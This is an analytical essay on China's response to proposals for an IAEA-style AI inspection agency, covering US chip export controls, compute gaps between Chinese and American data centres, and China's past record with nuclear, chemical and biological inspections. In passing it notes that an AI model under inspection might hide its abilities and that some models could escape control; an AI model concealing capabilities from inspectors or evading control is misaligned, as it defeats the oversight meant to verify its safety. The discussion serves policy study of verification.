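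The field is growing quickly. Fudan launched a journal, Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), whose first issue included work by Xu Peixi on UN arms-control talks about autonomous weapons and by Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu on international organisations. Few of the scholars who have written about the nuclear comparison so far are engineers or lawyers. None appears to be a specialist in IAEA safeguards, although such specialists would know best which parts of an inspector's job could be done at a data centre.

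## Why do many in China see Western proposals as containment?

Su and Jia worried that nuclear-style rules for AI would remind latecomers of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted them. Many Chinese officials and commentators go further and regard Western plans to limit AI as containment, a policy of holding back China's development by denying it technology or a say in the rules. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times wrote in an editorial that his essay was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

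The editorial's view had some basis. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". The Foreign Ministry's complaint about fear-mongering was therefore a response to both the proposed slowdown and the proposed chip ban.

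### The argument

A nonproliferation regime fixes who may hold a technology, as the NPT did by limiting nuclear weapons to states that had tested one before 1967. The United States already keeps its best AI chips from China, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. An agency that controlled inputs would have to decide who may have advanced chips, and its members would start negotiating from the current distribution. US restrictions that a future president could lift would then become an international rule that China had agreed to.

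This version connects official complaints about the chip controls to Su and Jia's point about latecomers. None of the Chinese officials or scholars quoted here says that an agency would turn the controls into law.

That last step is also the most doubtful. A treaty could also require suppliers to sell chips to any country that admitted inspectors, much as the NPT promises access to civilian nuclear technology. The argument therefore depends on predicting that Washington would never agree to such terms, and most of the evidence for that prediction comes from what Washington has done so far.

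### American chip controls since 2022

After the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, responded with two slower models for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced rules that covered those too. International Business Times pointed out that Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative the next day.

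The timing suggests that the Initiative may have been a reply, but does not prove it. Chinese officials are unlikely to have written eleven proposals for a major forum overnight, and the complaint predates the Initiative. In July 2023, Zhang Jun told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

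In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This objection applies to groups meant to obstruct other countries, so China did not contradict it by joining the Bletchley declaration. It would not apply to an inspection agency open to all countries either, but it probably would to a coalition of democracies that pooled its computing power, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) has proposed.

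In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an AI diffusion framework that resembled a nonproliferation regime more closely than any earlier rule did. About eighteen allies could buy chips freely, most countries faced limits on how many they could import, and states under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Su and Jia called it an attempt to build a "technology blockade circle" with Cold War methods of arms control. They predicted that it would push China to develop substitutes, and argued that DeepSeek's open models had already shown that the blockade was ineffective.

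The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. That December, Trump decided to license some advanced chips for export, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). By March 2026, Washington was combining tiered reviews of chip sales with a programme to export packages of American chips, models and standards, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

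The United States tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. Data centres anywhere now need an American licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers. Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying one country's laws to companies in another, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

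The remote-access rule supports the Chinese case in a way Guo did not mention, because it sorts customers by where their parent company is based, regardless of what they are training. A Chinese company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia for weather forecasting falls under the same rule as one building a model that could escape control. An agency concerned with safety would have to distinguish between the two.

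Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks the changes in US policy between administrations matter less than what the administrations have in common. In a 2026 Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, she says that the first Trump administration targeted particular companies, Biden's targeted each stage of frontier AI development, and the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology. All three treated China as the main strategic competitor in AI. The policy changes weaken the claim that the controls amount to a permanent freeze, but they also explain why Chinese negotiators might prefer to wait for a friendlier president rather than sign a treaty based on current policy.

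### Chips that report their location

A chip register would work better if inspectors could check each chip's location. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to give advanced chips a way to verify their location. One method is to have the chip answer a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

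On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Congress had not passed Cotton's bill, so Beijing was objecting to a possible tracking requirement, although it may also have wanted to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

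Under Cotton's bill, information about chips in China would go to American exporters and, through them, to the US government. An international agency could track chips in both Tennessee and Inner Mongolia and share what it found with both governments. That would remove the inequality, but it wouldn't reassure a regulator who feared hidden functions in foreign hardware. Since more and more Chinese data centres use Huawei's chips, Huawei would also have to build in a tracking function, and American officials would have to trust it.

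### Accusations of copying

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October the US government had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over "theft of trade secrets". China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions malicious and credited the companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

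A chip register would not detect distillation, because a developer can do it with an ordinary account on someone else's model. American negotiators would therefore probably want limits on access to models too, and Chinese negotiators would see themselves losing access to another input. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes a possible gap of up to nine months between Chinese models and their competitors partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

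### What a freeze would lock in

The nine-month gap is small compared with the gap in hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer what was inside. The result was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the study found none close to Colossus 2.

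The United States also hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Part of the gap comes from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, the research group behind these studies, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold.

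The kind of limit a treaty set would determine what it locked in. The table applies three possible limits to Horinger and Colossus 2, using Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents. The 50% growth rate is only an illustration.

| Limit | Horinger after three years | Colossus 2 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each site stays at its present size | 81,000 | 1.1 million |
| Each site may grow 50% a year | 273,000 | 3.8 million |
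| No site may exceed 1.1 million | Up to 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

Equal growth rates would keep the ratio at 14 to 1 and more than triple the absolute gap, even though they look fair. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability could have a similar effect, depending on whether it applied to the world's best model or to each developer. A shared ceiling would favour China if it could get the chips to reach it. If American export controls stayed in force, China could use little of that room to grow.

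This may explain why opponents of a treaty in both countries expect to lose from it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would cheat. Critics in both countries could be right to expect a loss, because a shared ceiling would help the country that is catching up, while a freeze on current hardware would help the leader.

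### Objections that equal rules would not answer

Most official complaints are about discrimination. In November 2026 Mao Ning condemned "discriminatory lists" (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). Two years earlier, Fu Cong told the Security Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (Minlu Zhang, *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). Someone who objects only to discrimination could accept inspections that also covered the United States.

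Other objections apply to any inspection or limit, however even-handed. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. A cap would not meet that standard even if it bound American companies just as tightly.

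Equal treatment would not remove the objection about secrecy either. Cai Cuihong suggests that China and the United States could develop common ways of testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons or whether its agents depart from human objectives, provided neither side discloses its commercial secrets or core technologies. She does not expect cooperation on advanced chips or training data soon. Her position would allow shared tests but rule out most of what an IAEA-style inspector would do on a site visit.

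Some checks don't require entering a building. Cottier and Bye assessed Horinger using only satellite images, company documents and sales estimates. But their highest estimate was about four times their lowest, and no one can tell from rooftop cooling units which model is running inside. Satellites could help enforce a limit on data centre size much better than a limit on what companies train there.

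### Replies to the containment argument

China is privileged under the NPT, so it cannot easily object to unequal treaties in principle. An AI treaty might also put China on the privileged side, because it and the United States are well ahead of everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows heavily from nuclear strategy, but the proliferation it warns about is to rogue actors who could use AI for hacking or making viruses. For great powers it proposes deterrence, with each side ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, which is adversarial but treats China as a peer.

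Those who see the proposals as containment assume that an agency would privilege the United States and restrict China. If it privileged both, the developing countries whose cause China champions at the UN would have the most reason to complain. Chinese diplomats would then have to defend the kind of privilege they now attack.

Some Western proposals do offer access in exchange for safeguards. In 2024 the American legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", whose name recalls the 1953 American "Atoms for Peace" plan that led to the IAEA. Members would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. But they would also use tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. If the United States and its allies founded it, China would first encounter Chips for Peace as another set of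 export controls, and might never receive the shared benefits.

Western safety proposals often combine cooperation with an effort to stay ahead of China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. It also proposes extending the American lead over China, partly to "increase US leverage in international negotiations". The fuller version from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. A Chinese reader can reasonably see this as an attempt to bargain from strength, which is different from refusing to bargain. China also has its own leverage, including its control of rare earths.

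Export controls also have security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits on sensitive technology. Mao's remark about discriminatory lists came after a reporter asked about Nvidia chips that had reportedly reached Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese institution known for its defence research. Mao said she was not aware of the case. No government would want to supply a rival's weapons programmes, and China has made similar judgements about its own exports. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that covered foreign companies making products abroad, though it suspended them the next month.

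American politicians weaken this defence when they talk about winning. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Trump, asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, answered that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Washington can have both motives. China's decision about an agency depends less on which motive is stronger than on whether the controls would loosen once inspectors had ruled out military use. The United States does not appear to have publicly offered to loosen them on those terms.

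### What terms would answer the objection?

Chinese officials ask for better treatment but rarely say what they would give in return. The Initiative calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry asked Washington to revoke its discriminatory measures and make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. In November it asked for a return to consultation and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). None of these statements offers inspections in exchange for access to chips.

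Researchers are more specific about where to cooperate than about the terms. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which contrasts Chinese openness with American controls, still considers joint governance of the most dangerous AI feasible, including models that could help make biological weapons. Cai Cuihong suggests that governments notify one another of serious model accidents. Neither the institute nor Cai makes cooperation conditional on ending chip controls.

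Judging by the objections, a proposal that answered the charge of containment would need to apply the same threshold to American and Chinese developers, set a ceiling instead of a growth rate, open the same kinds of sites to inspectors in both countries, and commit suppliers to sell chips to data centres that passed inspection. The Council on Foreign Relations in New York calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, which gives an idea of what Washington would concede by agreeing to the chip sales.

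Such an offer might be less attractive to Beijing than it sounds, since China's own regulator has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. But it would help show which of the two kinds of objection matters more. If China turned down equal inspections with guaranteed supplies, its complaint about unequal rules would be much less convincing, and a desire for secrecy or unrestricted development would seem the likelier reason.

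## What does China's record with nuclear and chemical inspections suggest?

No government has offered China equal inspections of AI, but China has had to decide several times whether to admit inspectors under other agreements. Some of the same officials handle AI and arms control. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, also heads its arms control department, and the ministry's *Statements and Documents* lists his remarks on AI beside his statements on nuclear weapons. Fu Cong, who speaks for China on AI at the UN, used to run the same department.

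### From hostility to membership

In the 1960s China denounced the NPT as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons to themselves. The government in Beijing did not hold China's UN seat until 1971 and had no part in writing the treaty. China stayed out for 24 years, even though the treaty let it keep its weapons. So giving China a privileged place does not guarantee that it will accept rules other countries wrote. In its 2026 report to the treaty's members, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's Foreign Ministry still explains the Chinese bomb as a way to "break the nuclear monopoly".

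China joined the IAEA in 1984, when it was looking abroad for reactors. At the agency's annual conference in September 1985, Chinese delegate Zhou Ping offered to put "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards "at an appropriate time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. A later account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits the word "some". China had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States two months before the offer, which probably helps explain the timing, since members of Congress wanted assurances about proliferation.

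China and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement on 20 September 1988, and it entered into force a year later, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). China joined the NPT in March 1992. France had already announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. China signed an additional protocol in December 1998 and brought it into force in March 2002, before any other nuclear-weapon state.

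### What a voluntary offer involves

Like the other nuclear-weapon states, China has a voluntary-offer agreement. China lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The list never includes military sites, so the inspections reveal almost nothing about the rest of China's nuclear programme.

The arrangement exists partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared in the 1960s that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open some of their own civilian plants to inspection. The arrangement also gives the agency practice with new designs. In China, for example, it helped develop safeguards for a new type of gas-cooled reactor.

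China's Foreign Ministry reported that by April 2026 China had put 30 facilities on its list for IAEA safeguards, including a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. China was operating 59 power reactors in July 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025). The two figures can't be compared directly, because one facility can hold several reactors and the 30 include research reactors. But China chooses which facilities to list, while in a state without nuclear weapons safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear material.

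China runs about one in seven of the world's power reactors. Yet all 30 listed facilities, even if the IAEA had selected every one, would have made up little more than 2% of the roughly 1,300 it inspected worldwide in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). The additional protocol did little to change this. It mainly commits China to reporting its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, which helps inspectors find undeclared work in those states.

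The "full-scope review" in ExchangeMonitor's headline was instead a 12-day assessment of how China regulates nuclear safety, which a team of 24 experts finished in July 2025. The team praised China's progress and suggested improvements in areas such as inspections and emergency preparedness, according to the IAEA. Governments invite these reviews and decide what to do with the advice. China also hosted one in 2016, so it seems comfortable with foreign scrutiny on those terms.

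### Hundreds of chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 with China as an original member, is the best evidence that China can accept intrusive inspection. It gives no group of members special privileges. Every member must declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has, and inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy the two largest stockpiles.

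The convention also covers ordinary industry. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts report to their government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW each year. The OPCW selects plants to inspect and gives a few days' notice. Its inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and may take samples to check that nobody is producing a warfare agent. The convention limits inspections of lower-risk plants to 20 a year in any one country.

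China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, or about 25 a year, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's delegation to the OPCW (2025) said that more than 500 of these were industry inspections and that China pays over 20% of the organisation's budget. China's arms control white paper of November 2025, in the text carried by China Daily, says the country has more declared industrial facilities and has received more inspections than any other. These are China's own figures, though the OPCW has records it could check them against. The inspection totals reflect the size of China's chemical industry more than the government's enthusiasm for inspections, since a country with more plants gets more visits.

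The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges Japan to destroy, at its own expense, the chemical weapons its forces abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. China could not easily get this commitment elsewhere. The weapons have been found at more than 120 locations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At an OPCW conference in November 2025, Chinese delegates pressed Japan to move faster, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). A year later, the ministry called these weapons the biggest practical obstacle to a world without chemical weapons. China would weaken its claim against Japan if it discredited the inspectors. An AI agency would give China no comparable claim unless its founders added one, such as a right to buy chips.

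The convention's most intrusive provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. The site's managers can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, but they must offer another way to answer the accusation.

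Chinese negotiators had worried that other governments would abuse challenge inspections. In 1993, after China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but before it ratified, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, but the United States did not apologise. China ratified the convention anyway. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so it is unclear whether China would admit one. American compliance is uncertain too, because US law lets the president refuse on national security grounds.

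### The test ban and the missing plutonium reports

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced test, but has not ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. China, the United States and Russia are among those whose ratification is still missing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

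China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has stated no objection to it, but has not ratified it. Its Foreign Ministry says that China supports the treaty's early entry into force, has kept its moratorium on testing and has made "significant progress" on domestic preparations. Analysts usually infer that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

In the meantime, China has agreed to host 11 of the treaty's monitoring stations and a laboratory. Six of the stations had been certified by August 2025. The stations detect seismic waves, low-frequency sound or radioactive particles from explosions around the world, so hosting them reveals little about China. An on-site inspection of its test area would reveal much more, and Chinese negotiators wanted to make such inspections hard to start. The United States and China agreed that an inspection would need the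 votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

The United States alleges that China carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equivalent to ten tons of TNT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). China denies testing. Neither side can request an inspection because the nuclear test-ban treaty is not in force. On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Three days later senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed such visits. If CNN was right, China was more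 flexible in private than it wanted to appear, but settling the matter would require a denial from named institutions on both sides.

Plutonium is a clearer case of China becoming less open. In 1997 China and eight other states agreed to send the IAEA annual figures on their civilian plutonium. China stopped after its report for the end of 2016, which declared about 41 kilograms of separated plutonium. China has since been building reprocessing plants and fast reactors, which could give it far more plutonium, some of it suitable for weapons.

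Beijing does not appear to have explained the change in detail, and it broke no treaty. Its general policy is that states should be transparent voluntarily and according to their own circumstances, since releasing sensitive information can undermine stability. But in October 2026 Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, complained that an unnamed state, clearly Japan, was piling up plutonium with no credible civilian use, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Japan still publishes its plutonium figures, so others can check how much it has.

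### Refusing three-way arms talks

Donald Trump wants China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that joining would be unfair, unreasonable and, for now, impossible, because China's forces were in a different class from the other two. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control, said China would join talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, which he did not expect.

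A nuclear arms treaty would probably subject China to inspections as well as limits. Under New START, which lapsed in February 2026, Russia and the United States could each inspect the other's strategic nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026). China has never accepted such inspections of its nuclear forces. A weaker power has a particular reason for secrecy, because an enemy that knows where its missiles are might destroy them before it can respond.

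China softened its tone on 19 November 2026, when Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, but the three leaders set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted. Trump said that morning that the Chinese still ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. An earlier round of US-China nuclear talks, in November 2023, was not followed by another because China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan. An unrelated dispute could disrupt an AI inspection agreement in the same way.

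### Verification in biology

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a system to check compliance until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. China has since publicly called for the talks to resume and produce a binding agreement with verification. Chinese diplomats also stress access to technology. Shen (2025) says in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* that eliminating the biological and chemical threat and sharing the benefits of the science are both in the common interest of humankind.

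On paper, then, China is more willing than the United States to accept biological inspections. But China gives up nothing by supporting inspections that Washington opposes, and the same is true of its support for an international AI institution. China's response to investigations into the origin of COVID-19 is better evidence of how willing it is to open its laboratories. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second phase of investigation that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, said the plan defied common sense and science and that China would not accept it. The WHO had no legal right of entry and was not looking for weapons, but its proposal was about as close as outsiders have come to asking to inspect a sensitive Chinese research laboratory.

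### What separates the cases

| Arrangement | Equal rules? | China's position | Secrets at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | No, they favour China | Recognised nuclear power | Few, as China picks the sites | Accepted |
| Chemical inspections | Yes | Very large industry, no declared stockpile | Mostly commercial | Accepted |
| Test ban | Yes | Far fewer past tests than the US | Test site | Signed, not ratified |
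| Plutonium reports | Yes, among nine states | Small declared stock, likely to grow | Possible weapons material | Stopped |
| Three-way arms talks | Terms never agreed | About an eighth of the US arsenal | Missiles and warheads | Refused |
| Biological inspections | Terms never agreed | Large industry | Research laboratories | Supported in principle |

The risk to military secrets is a better guide than equality to which arrangements China accepts. Every arrangement that China has resisted touches its nuclear weapons, while the two it has accepted have little to do with them. Chinese officials talk most about equality, but China accepted safeguards that favour it and stopped sending plutonium reports that eight other states had also promised. With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether China guards military secrets in general or only nuclear ones.

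### An inspection in Inner Mongolia

Suppose China and the United States have joined an AI agency, and the agency asks to visit Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. The inspectors want to count the chips, compare the computing logs with the training run the operator declared, and test the finished model on site.

China would be more likely to accept inspections if the same rules applied to every country. If the agency also inspected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee under those rules, the visit would be much like a chemical inspection. When the OPCW discussed AI in October 2024, China's delegation called for equal rights, opportunities and rules in its statement, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, as the Global AI Governance Initiative had. But if Washington insisted on exempting some sites for national security, China would want exemptions too. The two might then settle for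 a voluntary offer agreement for AI, in which each government lists the data centres it is willing to open. That is probably the easiest agreement to reach, but it would give little assurance about the most dangerous training runs.

China's relative weakness suggests it would refuse inspections meant to enforce a limit. Horinger has about a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, a wider gap than the one between the Chinese and American nuclear arsenals, and Chinese diplomats could reuse their "different class" argument. China takes a similar approach to weapons material. The other four nuclear-weapon states say they have stopped producing it for weapons, but China has announced no such halt and prefers a verifiable treaty. It insists on negotiating one in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus and has been deadlocked for decades.

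Inspections that only checked safety would not freeze any country's capabilities, so China's weakness in chips would matter less. The comparison with missiles may not hold either, because China hides missiles partly so that they can survive an attack, whereas satellites can already see the data centers at Horinger.

Whether a data centre held military secrets would depend on who used it. A data centre that trained only a shopping assistant would resemble a chemical plant, with trade secrets but no military ones. One that also rented computing power to a defence institute would be closer to a weapons laboratory, and inspectors might be unable to tell the two apart without reading the logs that China wanted to protect. The OPCW's practice of covering sensitive equipment suggests a partial solution, in which inspectors could run agreed tests on a machine inside the site and leave with the results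 but not the model.

The chemical precedent is weakest on protecting company secrets during inspections. A sampling test can show that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing how the company makes its pesticide. No test yet gives similar assurance about an AI model, which might hide its abilities. Inspectors would therefore ask for more access, which could expose the model's weights to theft.

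China's response would also depend on what prompted the request. If the agency chose Horinger by lot or from an annual schedule, officials could treat the visit as routine. If the request followed an American accusation that Huawei was hiding a dangerous model, they would probably respond as they did in August 2026, when the United States and others complained about notice of a missile test, apparently China's July launch from a submarine. Guo Jiakun called the complaint politically motivated and accused those behind it of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Yet China says it notified the United States, Russia and others before launching a missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so it does not reject notification in principle.

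Pressure can still work when China gets something in return. In 1997 China promised the United States not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the United States then allowed nuclear trade with China under their 1985 agreement. Offering China chips in exchange for accepting inspections would follow the same logic.

China's arms control officials might also object to creating a corps of AI inspectors before countries agree on what AI developers may not do. In its 2026 report on the NPT, the ministry opposed developing verification measures apart from specific treaties, or using a single template for every treaty. It was discussing nuclear disarmament, but the same reasoning would apply to AI.

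The age of the evidence also limits the conclusions it supports. China took on nearly all its inspection duties between 1984 and 2002, when it was poorer, wanted foreign technology and was trying to gain acceptance in international institutions. It needs that acceptance less now. Its more recent choices, to end the plutonium reports and stay out of arms talks, are probably a better guide to how it would treat a request to inspect a strategic technology. But those choices all concern nuclear weapons, and Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to treat data centres the same way.

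## Which Chinese scientists have endorsed international oversight, and of what kind?

Chinese officials have never said whether outsiders could check China's AI laboratories. Some of the country's best-known scientists have gone further. In joint statements with Western colleagues, they have called for red lines (AI capabilities or uses that nobody may develop or allow), compulsory registration of powerful models and, occasionally, international checks. In March 2024, thirteen people from Chinese universities, companies and research institutes called for multilateral institutions that could enforce limits on AI. No prominent Chinese group appears to have come closer to endorsing an IAEA-style agency. But none of the thirteen was speaking for the government, and most of the other statements contain much weaker proposals.

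### The regular signatories

Most of the statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Two of its four founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University. The other two, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, are Western. Going by the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 25 people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements. Yao is the only one of them listed on all four, and Zhang is listed on three.

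Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and runs Tsinghua's AI college. In a July 2025 interview, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, was arriving faster than expected, and he worried that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

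Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had the most official audience when he briefed the Security Council in July 2023. He said that nobody had given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect humanity. He thought that existing systems process information without really understanding it, so people should not let AI replace their judgement, least of all on using nuclear weapons. He wanted the UN to play a central role in setting up a framework for AI, but the only new body he suggested was a Security Council working group, which could have studied the problem without carrying out inspections.

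Zeng now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. MIRI quotes remarks that he and Xue Lan, another frequent signatory, made on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders. Xue, who has argued that WAICO complements the UN, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In some of these statements, the signatories call for much stricter oversight than WAICO offers.

### Ditchley, Beijing and Venice

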